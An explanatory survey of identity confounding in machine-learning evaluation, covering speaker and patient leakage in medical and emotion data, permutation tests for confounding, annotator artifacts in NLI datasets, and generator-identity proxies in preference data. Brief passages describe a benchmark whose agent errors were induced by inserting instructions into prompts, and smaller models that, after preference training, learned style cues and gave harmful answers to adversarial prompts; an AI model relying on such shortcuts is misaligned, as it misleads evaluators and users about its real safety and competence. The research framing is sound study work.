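In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers only on the passages without speech and kept speakers separate between training and testing. On an extended version of the depression interviews, features from wav2vec 2.0 gave a weighted F1 of 0.74 with either silence or the full recording. That is only modestly above the roughly 0.66 that always answering "not depressed" would give at the dataset's overall class shares. On TORGO, which contains recordings of 15 people with and without a motor speech disorder, the score was 0.90 with silence and 0.87 with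 full recordings. Background noise or microphone settings probably differed between the groups in TORGO, like the clinic's echo in the earlier example.

### When one person has several labels

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* measures identity confounding with a permutation test, but it covers only datasets in which each person has a single label. Having the same people in the training and test sets can also raise scores when people have several labels, because a model can learn how a particular person sounds in each state.

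Speech-emotion datasets are an example, since every actor performs every emotion. In October 2026, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven models from five published papers, once with speakers shared between training and testing and once with new speakers in the test. They call the difference in accuracy the speaker-memorisation gap. Retention is the accuracy on new speakers divided by the accuracy on shared ones. Over 21 combinations of model and dataset, the gap ranged from 6.9 to 63.1 points. Four of these combinations, together with an extra check on a larger dataset called EARS, show the variety:

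| Model | Dataset | Shared speakers | New speakers | Gap in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SAVEE, 4 actors | 88.12% | 25.00% | 63.12 | 28.4% |
| EmoFormer | EARS, 107 speakers | 80.43% | 49.55% | 30.88 | 61.6% |
| Recurrent network with attention | EMO-DB, 10 actors | 79.01% | 59.95% | 19.06 | 75.9% |
| Vision transformer | EMO-DB, 10 actors | 61.68% | 53.42% | 8.26 | 86.6% |
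| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | EMO-DB, 10 actors | 96.79% | 89.91% | 6.88 | 92.9% |

A small gap can mean that a model learned little, as with the vision transformer, so Baah-Mensah and Owusu advise reading the gap alongside the accuracy on shared speakers. Retention also makes weak models look better than they are, because it doesn't correct for guessing. Guessing among SAVEE's seven emotions gives 14.3% accuracy. Subtracting that from both scores reduces the convolutional network's retention from 28% to about 14%.

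They attribute the gap to memorised speakers, but their comparison did not match the training sets for size. SAVEE has four actors, so holding one out removes a quarter of the voices from training. Several models were also trained on copies of the recordings with added noise or shifted pitch. In the shared-speaker condition, these copies were made before the data was split, so versions of the same recording could appear in both training and testing. The copies can't explain the whole gap, because the recurrent network used none and still lost 19 to 31 points.

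Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that wav2vec 2.0 did well because its pretraining stripped out traits of individual speakers. This is unlikely, because in the depression study the frozen network's features identified the speaker 96% of the time. A simpler explanation is that its features already contain useful information about emotion, so the classifier gains less from learning individual voices.

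*Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (Yan, Simons and Urovi, May 2026) has a mixture of both situations. It used voice recordings that patients with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) made daily for three months. The task was to distinguish stable days from exacerbations, which are flare-ups lasting days or weeks. The AUC was 0.90 with a record-wise split of 8,704 recordings from 56 people, but fell to 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67) with a subject-wise split.

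This drop also has more than one cause. For the subject-wise test, Yan and colleagues excluded the 35 people with recordings in only one state, whose identity alone determined the label. They then balanced the two states within each remaining person, so that identity carried no information about the label. This left 1,052 recordings from 21 people, five of them for testing, so the model also had far less data to learn from. In the record-wise split, recordings from the same episode can also end up in both the training and test sets, because an exacerbation lasts for days, and a model may recognise how someone sounded that week.

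To test for reliance on speaker identity, Yan and colleagues converted every recording to a single target voice and trained a simpler classifier. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 with the record-wise split and from 0.62 to 0.44 with the subject-wise split. They take both drops as evidence of speaker bias, but such bias does not easily explain the subject-wise drop, because the test speakers were new and their labels were balanced. The conversion may also have damaged signs of illness, and the researchers acknowledge that it can introduce artefacts.

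### Smaller gaps in scans and eye photographs

Overlap does not always raise scores this much. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) examined 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients, each with one of three tumour types. They compared splits by image with splits by patient, keeping the number of images and the mix of tumours the same. For four networks, splitting by image raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 points. One network went from 93.9% to 98.2%, which eliminated about 70% of its errors. There was little room for a larger gain because the models already classified most new patients correctly.

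Li and Oluwadare also improved on the size-matched design by matching class balance as well as size. They kept the test images fixed and added to the training set either other images of the test patients or an equal number of images of other patients with the same tumour types. For two networks on two test sets, adding images of the test patients raised balanced accuracy by 5.9, 4.5, 1.9 and 0.2 points more than adding images of other patients. Only the 5.9-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Images of one patient also share a tumour and probably scanner settings, so even this design cannot isolate the effect of the patient's identity.

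*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, an October 2026 audit, examined a popular public collection that reuses these scans. The audit traced 201 of the collection's 1,600 test images to the original dataset, and 192 of those had another image of the same patient in the training set.

The effect is even smaller in eye photographs. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, found that including a patient's other eye in the training data raised AUC by only 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. This gives the model only one extra photograph per patient. Many of the patients also had a disease in only one eye, so recognising the patient would not determine the label.

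Results from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) can be much more like those from the depression interviews. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) studied a chronic stress dataset with 70 recordings from 17 people, 14 of whom had the same label in every recording. An earlier evaluation had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 when the same people appeared in the training and test data. Lin and colleagues tested three pretrained networks on new people and got between 0.43 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.50. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the training procedures differed and the 0.90 came from the best of four random splits, while the worst gave 0.67.

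### Training a model to discard identity

A common remedy is adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information about the speaker. An encoder turns each recording into a list of features, and two classifiers use them, one to predict the condition and one to name the speaker. Both classifiers learn in the usual way. But when the speaker classifier's adjustment passes back to the encoder, the program reverses its sign, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes naming the speaker harder. The encoder in effect minimises

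*L*<sub>condition</sub> − *λL*<sub>speaker</sub>,

where each *L* is a classifier's loss and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

In the depression study, the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model trained with the penalty scored 94.78% on shared speakers and 62.36% on new ones, narrowing the gap from 39 points to 32. Speaker identification fell from 91% to 67%, still about 26 times chance. For the version that combined all layers, the penalty lowered accuracy on new speakers from 70.31% to 66.57%. With only 38 test speakers, neither change in accuracy is strong evidence of the penalty's effect.

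Yan and colleagues had more success at removing identity. In their subject-wise test, the accuracy of checking whether two recordings came from the same speaker fell from 69% to 55%. But the AUC for detecting exacerbations stayed at 0.60, and the record-wise AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The method helped most in telling asthma exacerbations from COPD ones, raising the AUC on new speakers from 0.65 to 0.73. That test had five speakers, so one or two voices could account for the improvement. On a separate English-language dataset of 22 people, the AUC for telling the two diseases apart rose from 0.79 to 0.92.

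This approach also has a logical limit. If each person in the training data has a fixed label, anything that helps predict the label also narrows down who the person is. Features with no information about identity would therefore have none about the label either. The penalty conflicts with the diagnostic task, and training can only find a balance between them.

Identity can be removed from a model's features without losing the label when the label changes within each person. Lin and colleagues used EEG recordings of 36 people, each both at rest and doing mental arithmetic, and mathematically erased the directions in the features that separated one person from another. Accuracy at telling rest from arithmetic rose by 6 to 12 points. They could not run the same comparison for Alzheimer's disease, because erasing identity there also erases the diagnosis. For conditions that come and go, they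 recommend recording each person in both states. This is possible for depression if researchers follow people long enough to record them both ill and well. It is not possible for dementia, and they conclude that researchers need independent physiological evidence that a model's features reflect the disease.

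## A shuffling test for identity confounding

When a record-wise score is much higher than a subject-wise one, the model may be recognising people, or the subject-wise score may be too low. Researchers argued over these two explanations in 2017, after Saeb and colleagues warned against record-wise splits in diagnosis. The argument led to a test that can distinguish between the explanations by shuffling diagnoses among the people in the dataset.

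### The dispute over splitting by person

Saeb and colleagues want developers to test diagnostic models on new people, because the models are meant for new patients. In a reply to their critics, they remark that with a record-wise split of a small dataset, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. Among the 47 studies in their review from which they could extract an accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13% with subject-wise splits. The studies covered different problems, so the type of split may not explain the whole gap.

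Saeb and colleagues also ran both splits on phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. The record-wise error was about 2% even with two people in the data. The subject-wise error was 27% when they trained on one person and tested on another, and fell to about 7% when they trained on 29 people and tested on the thirtieth.

That fall also supports the main objection, which Max Little, a reviewer of the original paper, raised in a published exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He argues that people can differ so much that removing one of them from the training data removes part of the pattern the model needs. The model then under-fits, missing a real relationship, and its test score is too low. This explanation fits the activity data well. Everyone did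 all six activities, so identity did not reveal the label, and a model trained on one person had too little variety to learn from.

Little also argued that if each person's records cluster around that person's typical values but are otherwise independent, a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the standard theory of testing requires, while a split by person does not. He showed speech data from Parkinson's patients that appeared to fit these assumptions. For one feature, each person's values differed significantly from everybody else's, yet successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

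The weak point of this argument is that the independent records all come from a fixed set of people, so a random split estimates how well the model will do on more records from those people. That estimate is useful only if the model will be used on people whose records it was trained on. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed with Saeb and colleagues that the intended use should decide how to split the data.

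Two papers on cross-validation, in which researchers hold out each part of a dataset in turn and average the errors, make the condition precise. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved that the estimate is unbiased if the held-out records relate to the training records in the same way as future records will. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended this to classifiers. For a label *y* and a prediction *ŷ* that are each 0 or 1, their formula becomes

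error in use − error in cross-validation = 2 × [Cov<sub>CV</sub>(*ŷ*, *y*) − Cov<sub>use</sub>(*ŷ*, *y*)],

where the covariance, Cov, measures how closely predictions follow labels. Take a model that only recognises people, in a dataset where half of them are ill. Its covariance is 0.25 in record-wise cross-validation and zero on new people, so an apparent error of 0% becomes 50%. If the model will serve the same people, both covariances are 0.25 and the estimate needs no correction.

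For diagnosis this exception hardly matters, because the people in the dataset already have a diagnosis. Saeb and colleagues are right that the test should use new people. But Little correctly points out that a score from a handful of people can underestimate how well a model will do once a team trains it on many more. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of a gap comes from recognition and how much from under-fitting. Matching the amount of training data, as Yeh and colleagues later did for depression, doesn't separate the two either, because the training set can still lack people who resemble the test speakers.

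### Reassigning labels person by person

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, proposed two tests for this. The disease-recognition test keeps the same people in the training and test sets but gives each person a random diagnosis:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set. Train a classifier on the real labels and note its test score, *m*₀.
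2. Shuffle the labels between people, giving all of one person's records the same new label in both sets.
3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels, and score it against the shuffled labels of the test records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.

In Saeb and colleagues' walking-speed example, persons A and B have Parkinson's disease, C and D are healthy, and each person's walking speed never changes.

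| Record | Set | Speed (m/s) | Real label | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Training | 0.6 | ill | healthy | ill |
| A2 | Test | 0.6 | ill | healthy | ill |
| B1 | Training | 0.2 | ill | ill | healthy |
| B2 | Test | 0.2 | ill | ill | healthy |
| C1 | Training | 1.0 | healthy | ill | ill |
| C2 | Test | 1.0 | healthy | ill | ill |
| D1 | Training | 0.4 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
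| D2 | Test | 0.4 | healthy | healthy | healthy |

A classifier that memorizes the label for each speed gets all four test records right with the real labels and with either shuffle, so its perfect score on the real labels is no evidence that it detects Parkinson's.

The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. With *R* shuffles and scores *m*\*,

*p* = (number of shuffles with *m*\* ≥ *m*₀) / *R*.

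A small *p*-value means that the real diagnoses are easier to predict than random groupings of the same people, which suggests that the classifier has learned something about the disease. In the table, every shuffle ties with the real labels, so *p* is 1. Four people would be too few anyway, because there are only six ways to label two of them ill. One of the six is the real labelling, so an exhaustive test could never give a *p*-value below 1/6. With 11 patients and 11 healthy people, there are 705,432 ways to assign the labels.

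A high score on shuffled labels has to come from telling individuals apart, because real signs of disease barely help to predict a random label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues measure scores by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random record labelled "ill" above a random one labelled "healthy". Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a classifier can identify exactly which of 22 people are really ill, 11 in all, but cannot otherwise distinguish them. In about 60% of shuffles, five or six of the 11 people labelled "ill" are really ill, and the classifier's AUC is then only about 0.55. If scores across shuffles are typically far above that, the classifier must be using information about individuals, which it can reuse because each person has the same label in training and testing.

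The information that identifies a person can also come from their surroundings. Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues (2017), in *On the analysis of personalized medication response*, had already tried the person-by-person shuffle on phone data from 10 Parkinson's patients and 10 healthy people. A classifier predicted random groupings about as well as the real diagnoses. The researchers suggest that the length of the room could identify someone in a walking task, because people in shorter rooms turn round more often.

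### Shuffling the records as well

The identity-confounding test checks whether the median score on shuffled labels, *M*, is higher than chance would produce. It needs a comparison in which nobody is recognisable. To create one, the researchers shuffle the measurements across all records, regardless of whose they are. In the table above, A's training record might receive a speed of 1.0 and A's test record a speed of 0.2. They then run the person-by-person label shuffle on these scrambled records and take the median score, *M*\*. Repeating the whole procedure *R* times gives

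*p* = (number of record shuffles with *M*\* ≥ *M*) / *R*.

Because the scrambled records contain no usable information about people or disease, the values of *M*\* lie close to 0.5.

Both formulas can give a *p*-value of exactly zero, and several of the published results are zero. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain that this understates the probability, because even a very large random sample of shuffles leaves some uncertainty. If *b* of the *R* shuffles match or beat the real result, they recommend (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1) as a safe value. A reported zero from 1,000 shuffles then becomes about 0.001, which changes none of the conclusions here.

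The identity-confounding test takes a great deal of computing. With 1,000 record shuffles and 300 label shuffles for each, it means training 300,000 classifiers. For AUC there is a shortcut that needs only the label shuffles. If a classifier is guessing on *n*₁ ill and *n*₀ healthy test records, and no two records get the same score, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

*φ* = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₀)].

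With 550 records of each kind, *φ* is 0.017, so a shuffled median of 0.95 would be about 26 standard deviations above guessing. Chaibub Neto and colleagues call the resulting probability a pseudo *p*-value, because it comes from comparing a median with the distribution of single scores. Single scores vary more than medians do, so a small pseudo *p*-value is good evidence of identity confounding, but a large one doesn't rule it out.

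### Simulated patients

The researchers first applied the tests to simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In one case they generated 10 to 20 records for each of 20 people, 13 labelled ill and 7 healthy. Successive records from the same person resembled each other, but the disease had no effect on the measurements. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.80 with a record-wise split, by recognising people, and 0.57 with a subject-wise split. The median AUC with shuffled labels was 0.77, and the AUC with the real labels was not significantly higher (*p* = 0.30).

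Another simulation used Little's model, in which people have different averages but their records are otherwise independent. The disease again had no effect, yet the record-wise AUC was 0.89, with a *p*-value of 0.47 for disease recognition. So identity can confound a record-wise split even when each person's records are otherwise independent.

When the researchers added a disease effect to the first simulation, the AUC was 0.97 with the record-wise split and 0.95 with the subject-wise split. Both splits gave a disease-recognition *p*-value of zero. The record-wise classifier was also using identity, which shows that a classifier can learn both disease and identity.

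In another simulation, people differed only in whether they were ill. The shuffled median was 0.55, and the identity-confounding test gave a *p*-value of zero. Chaibub Neto and colleagues count this as identity confounding caused by the disease. But nothing in such data distinguishes one ill person from another, and a classifier that detected only the real diagnoses would score about 0.55 on the shuffled labels. A significant result with a median this close to 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that a classifier recognises individuals.

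### Parkinson's disease on the phone

The real data came from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease did short tasks on their iPhones at home. The researchers chose 11 patients and 11 healthy participants with at least 100 records each, all men and matched on age. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 13 voice features and, separately, on 41 features of how people tapped the screen.

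For voice, the record-wise AUC was 0.952, which would normally indicate an excellent diagnostic test. But the median AUC on shuffled labels was 0.954 (*p* = 0.58), so the classifier could separate a random half of these men from the other half as well as it separated patients from healthy participants. In 30 record-wise splits, the *p*-value never fell below 0.05. A subject-wise split gave no sign of disease recognition either (*p* = 0.72).

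Tapping data also identified people, but less strongly, and this time the real labels beat the shuffled ones (*p* = 0.014). The subject-wise result was weaker (*p* = 0.055) and varied more between splits. The researchers accept that some under-fitting was probably responsible, because the participants were few and varied.

They then repeated the analysis with larger groups of 42 and 240 people for voice, and 48 and 290 for tapping. Record-wise AUCs fell, as expected if the classifiers had been recognising people, since it is harder to tell people apart in a larger group. The larger groups also had fewer records per person, with a minimum of 50 and then 10, which probably made recognition harder too. For tapping, the disease-recognition *p*-values tended to fall as the group grew, especially with subject-wise splits. For voice, the real AUC began to approach the top of the shuffled range with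 240 people, but none of the 30 splits gave a *p*-value below 0.05.

Little's explanation therefore holds for part of the tapping result. More participants made the disease easier to detect in new people, as expected if the model had been under-fitting. It cannot account for the voice result, because the shuffling test put every participant in both the training and test sets. No kind of person was missing from training, yet the classifier still scored 0.954 on meaningless labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues conclude that under-fitting alone does not explain the gap between the two splits. They are less sure why the voice classifier failed to detect the disease, and suggest that poor processing of noisy recordings may have hidden a real signal.

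### When recognition hides a real signal

The data may contain real signs of the condition even if the *p*-value on a record-wise split is large. If a classifier can predict almost any labels by recognising people, its score is already high, and signs of disease can raise it only slightly.

This happened in a study of how children reach for a bottle. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,600 movements by 20 children with autism and 20 without. The record-wise accuracy was 100%, but *p* was 0.17 against shuffled labels. No shuffle can beat a perfect score, so about one in six must have matched it. With a subject-wise split, the accuracy fell to 75% but was significantly better than chance (*p* = 0.01). Someone who ran the disease-recognition test only on the record-wise split would have missed the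 difference between the groups.

The same study supports both sides of the 2017 dispute. Subject-wise accuracy was at chance with 4 or 10 children in the training set, 61% with 20 and 75% with 39, so small training sets did cause under-fitting. But the classifier was also worse when Cavallo and colleagues chose its settings with record-wise splits. Its accuracy on new children was then 58%, no better than chance, compared with 75% when they used subject-wise splits. Record-wise splits can thus lead a team to choose settings that suit recognising people already in the training data.

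Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. Using EEG recordings from 63 people, 33 with depression, they trained a classifier to name the person, without giving it any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of whoever it named. This gave an AUC of 1.000 when they scored it by person. A classifier trained on the diagnoses scored 0.9996 on individual segments with a random split and 0.939 with a subject-wise one. Identity alone could explain the near-perfect score, but something in the recordings also predicted depression in new people.

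### Choosing a split, and what the tests leave open

For a new dataset, Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommended the following procedure in 2017:

1. Run the disease-recognition test with a record-wise split and see how far the shuffled scores lie above guessing.
2. Calculate the pseudo *p*-value. If it indicates identity confounding, use a subject-wise split.
3. If it does not, or if the score is something other than AUC, run the full identity-confounding test.
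4. If that test finds no confounding, keep the record-wise split. Otherwise, run the disease-recognition test again with a subject-wise split.

The last step is risky because a test on a small dataset may miss real confounding. The peer-reviewed version, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, reports identity confounding in two more Parkinson's voice datasets, of 32 and 40 people, and more firmly recommends subject-wise splits for diagnosis in general. It now presents the shuffling test mainly as a way for scientists and reviewers to check results that rest on record-wise splits.

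The test requires retraining the model many times, so it is more practical for random forests, which train quickly, than for large speech networks. If one training run takes ten minutes, 1,000 label shuffles take about a week on a single machine, and the 300,000 runs of the full identity-confounding test would take almost six years. The tests also assume a well-tuned classifier. A badly tuned one may fail to detect the disease or recognize the person, and the results would then wrongly suggest that the data contain no such information. The researchers chose random forests partly because they need little tuning.

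Age and sex can confound the result even with a subject-wise split. If the patients are older than the healthy participants, a classifier that detects age will score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones, and the disease-recognition test will give a small *p*-value. The researchers therefore matched participants on age. They used only men because too few women had contributed enough records. For datasets without such matching, *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) proposes restricted shuffles, which exchange labels only between people with the same value of the confounder, such as the same age group. These shuffles preserve the association between age and diagnosis, so the score on shuffled labels should indicate how much age contributes. But Chaibub Neto (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that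 this estimate can be biased. The estimate is accurate only when the confounder accounts for the entire association between the features and the disease.

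## Models that recognise who wrote or generated an example

Text can identify its author much as a recording identifies its speaker. This matters for language datasets because developers often pay a small group of people to write the examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied three such datasets. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

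| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Share from the top five workers | Accuracy without worker ID | Accuracy with worker ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The accuracies are for BERT, a pretrained language model. Geva and colleagues fine-tuned it twice on each dataset, once without the worker's ID and once with it added to every example. Adding the ID raised accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

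To predict a label from a writer's ID, a model also has to learn that writer's habits, as with the actors in the speech-emotion datasets. In MNLI, for instance, each worker wrote one sentence per label for every starting sentence, so all workers have the same mix of labels and the ID alone doesn't predict the label.

A model isn't normally given the author's ID, but it may be able to work out who wrote an example from the text. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and a BERT model trained to identify authors recognised that person with an F1 score of 0.8. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA workers, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. In MNLI, the scores were all below 0.5.

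### Unfamiliar workers and difficult questions

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from workers whose examples they had kept out of training, and compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five less productive workers. Accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the size of each drop is a rough estimate. In the other two datasets, only about half the groups showed a drop.

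Holding out one productive worker at a time gave mixed results. The author of 24% of OpenBookQA cost the model only 0.9 points, despite being easy to recognise, while another worker cost it 13.5. Some people may simply write harder questions than others. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the researchers added a control:

1. Train on everyone except one worker, and test on that worker's examples.
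2. Move a random 10% of the worker's examples into the training set, and remove the same number of other examples to keep its size constant.
3. Retrain and test on the worker's remaining examples. Repeat with 20% and 30%.

If a worker's questions are just hard, adding a few of them to the training data should barely change the model's accuracy on the rest. In both question datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive workers, so the model's unfamiliarity with their questions was a large part of the problem. The added questions may share topics as well as phrasing with the remaining ones, so the control doesn't identify what the model learned from them.

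Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, which suggests that its workers differed mainly in how difficult their examples were. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size and to its examples being spread more evenly among workers, but they did not test the two separately. MNLI has about 1,060 examples per worker, compared with 65 in OpenBookQA, so a model can learn more about each person's habits. But those habits probably help it less, because it can also learn the general task fairly well from 400,000 examples.

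### Leaving out part of the input

Putting different workers in the training and test sets doesn't expose habits that most workers share. In 2018, two groups looked for such habits by giving a classifier only half of each example. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, mainly studied SNLI, the predecessor of MNLI. SNLI's makers showed workers a photo caption, called the premise, and asked them to write three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

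Whether a hypothesis is true depends on the premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than chance. A simple classifier using single words and word pairs got 67.0% right, while always giving the most common answer would get 34.3%. On MNLI, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

The workers had found similar ways to write quickly. They often made a false sentence by negating something, so "nobody" and "never" indicated a contradiction. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal". Possibly true sentences tended to be longer, because workers added a cause or purpose. The instructions probably encouraged these habits, because their sample answers changed two dogs running through a field to "animals outdoors" for the true sentence and to puppies running "to catch a stick" for the possibly true one.

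This test is now called a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough for the task.
2. Reduce every training and test example to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, as in SNLI, but the classifier also did well on one dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older data. It scored 86.6% there, higher than the best published result for models that read both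 sentences.

### What the baseline can and cannot establish

A high score means that the dataset contains a proxy, but a model that receives the whole input may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best model that also saw the premise scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the proxies. But a model that used only the same cues as the classifier would get nearly all the hard examples wrong, so the best model must also have used the premise.

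Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models use the premise by rewriting premises so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false under the original premise, which puts her in a green field, and true under the edited one, which puts her in the Sahara. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples right for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for the sixth, from possibly true to definitely true. The model mostly followed the premise, but not always. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

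Xu and Gao found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) that a model's use of the cue can depend on whether it was trained on the labels. They examined benchmarks that test whether a language model can find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. In one set of 311 runs of a text game, the benchmark's makers had caused each error by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt. A classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty one every time. The insertion had also left a simpler cue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error in 310 of the runs.

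Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning, which moved the stopping point but not the error. All the models could use the stopping point as a cue, but only those fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels depended on it heavily. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Xu and Gao had not trained on the benchmark, had found 59% and 57% of the errors before the change, and their scores fell by 4 and 9 points. The smaller, fine-tuned models had scored almost 100%, and their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. Before fine-tuning, one of these smaller models had lost only 4.5 points from the same change.

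Even if a partial-input baseline scores low, a dataset can still contain cues that give away the label. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis. Every code word appeared with all three labels, but each pair identified a single label. As in the XOR task, a model needs both parts to get the label from the code words.

They also found a natural example in SNLI, where BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. With that one extra word, BERT solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the full premise. For instance, given the word "camera", it correctly rejected "The young boy is crying", probably because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

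### When a language model is the author

Developers now use language models to write many of their training examples, and this text also contains recognisable patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis can predict the labels of inference examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so language models seem to share some of these patterns.

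Chatbots also write differently enough to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to name which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the words barely reduced accuracy, so vocabulary alone is often enough to identify the chatbot. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy stayed above 90% when the prompts limited the length of the answers or ruled out formatting.

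The author's identity is a perfect proxy when it determines the label. This can happen in preference data, where each pair of outputs has a label for the better one. An easy way to make such pairs is to take every "better" answer from a strong model and every "worse" one from the model in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *More is Less* with safety-related prompts, using GPT-4o as the strong model. They trained six smaller models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

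The training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, yet the models often gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Models trained on pairs of their own answers were safer, although their loss fell much more slowly. The two groups scored about the same on general tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first group had learned to tell GPT-4o's style from their own instead of learning what makes an answer safe. A simple linear classifier could easily separate the two sets of answers. But GPT-4o's answers are very different from what the smaller models would write, which may make them poor training material for other reasons, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

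### Which generator made the video

In the safety experiment, the researchers built the link between author and label into the data. In video preference data, a similar link arises even though people judge every pair. Developers use these judgements to train reward models, which score outputs and thereby guide the training of a video generator. The two videos in a pair usually come from different generators. In October 2026, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, measured how well the generators' names alone predict which video people prefer:

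1. Divide a benchmark's comparisons into five parts.
2. For each pair of generators, use four of the parts to find out which one wins more often.
3. In the fifth part, predict that this generator wins every comparison between the two.
4. Repeat until each part has served as the test set.

The predictor never processes a video. If generators *i* and *j* supply a share *w*<sub>ij</sub> of the comparisons, and *i* wins a share *p*<sub>ij</sub> of those, its expected accuracy is

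Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub> × max(*p*<sub>ij</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>ij</sub>),

provided there are enough comparisons to identify the usual winner.

| Benchmark | Generators | Generator identity alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

VBench-2.0 compares four generators, which form only six pairs, so a predictor can simply memorise which generator is usually preferred in each pair. This predictor beats all nine reward models by at least 12 points. On GenAI-Bench, two reward models clearly beat this kind of predictor.

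The labels behind these figures may still be right, because better generators do make better videos. On VideoGen-RewardBench, a generator called Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. A perfect judge of video quality would presumably favour Kling most of the time, but a reward model that had only learned to recognise Kling's style could get a similar score. The judge and the model would differ on videos from unfamiliar generators, and on pairs of videos from the same generator. The second case is the important one for training. When Li and colleagues trained a generator, they compared the reward model's scores for eight videos that this generator had made from the same prompt, so recognising the generator couldn't help to rank them.

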